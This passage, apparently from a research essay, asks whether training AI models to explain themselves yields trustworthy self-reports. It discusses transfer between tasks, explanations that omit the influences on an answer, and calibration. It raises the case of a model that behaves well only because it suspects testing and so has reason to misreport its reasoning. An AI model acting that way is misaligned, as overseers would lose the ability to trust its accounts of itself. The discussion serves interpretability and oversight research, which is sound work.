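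Researchers can measure how far success carries over between different kinds of checkable question, and results so far vary. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour, and the skill carried over to questions with planted hints, which the training had not included. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict whether an inserted word or phrase had changed their answer. The correlation with the truth rose from near zero to over 0.66, but when the same models explained their answers, they struggled to mention the insertions that had influenced them. Only training that directly rewarded such mentions fixed this. If a skill can fail to carry over between two tasks this similar, researchers need separate evidence that it transfers to questions about unspoken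 suspicion. Transfer would be easier to infer for a tool that kept its uplift as the checkable questions grew less like those used to develop it.

Another difference is that Mayne and colleagues studied models with no obvious reason to misreport how they had reached an answer. They leave open whether their results would hold for a model that had such a reason. A model that behaves well only because it suspects it is being tested might have one, so success with honest explanations of medical predictions is weak evidence that its account of itself can be trusted.

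Finally, uplift is an average over many questions, but an investigator wants to know about one model on one occasion. An explanation method can help overall and still mislead every predictor in 6 per cent of cases. Researchers can identify those cases when the answers are checkable, but an investigator with an uncheckable question has only the stated probability to go on. It therefore matters whether claims given a probability of 90 per cent turn out to be true about 90 per cent of the time. Average uplift does not measure this, but the same experiments could.
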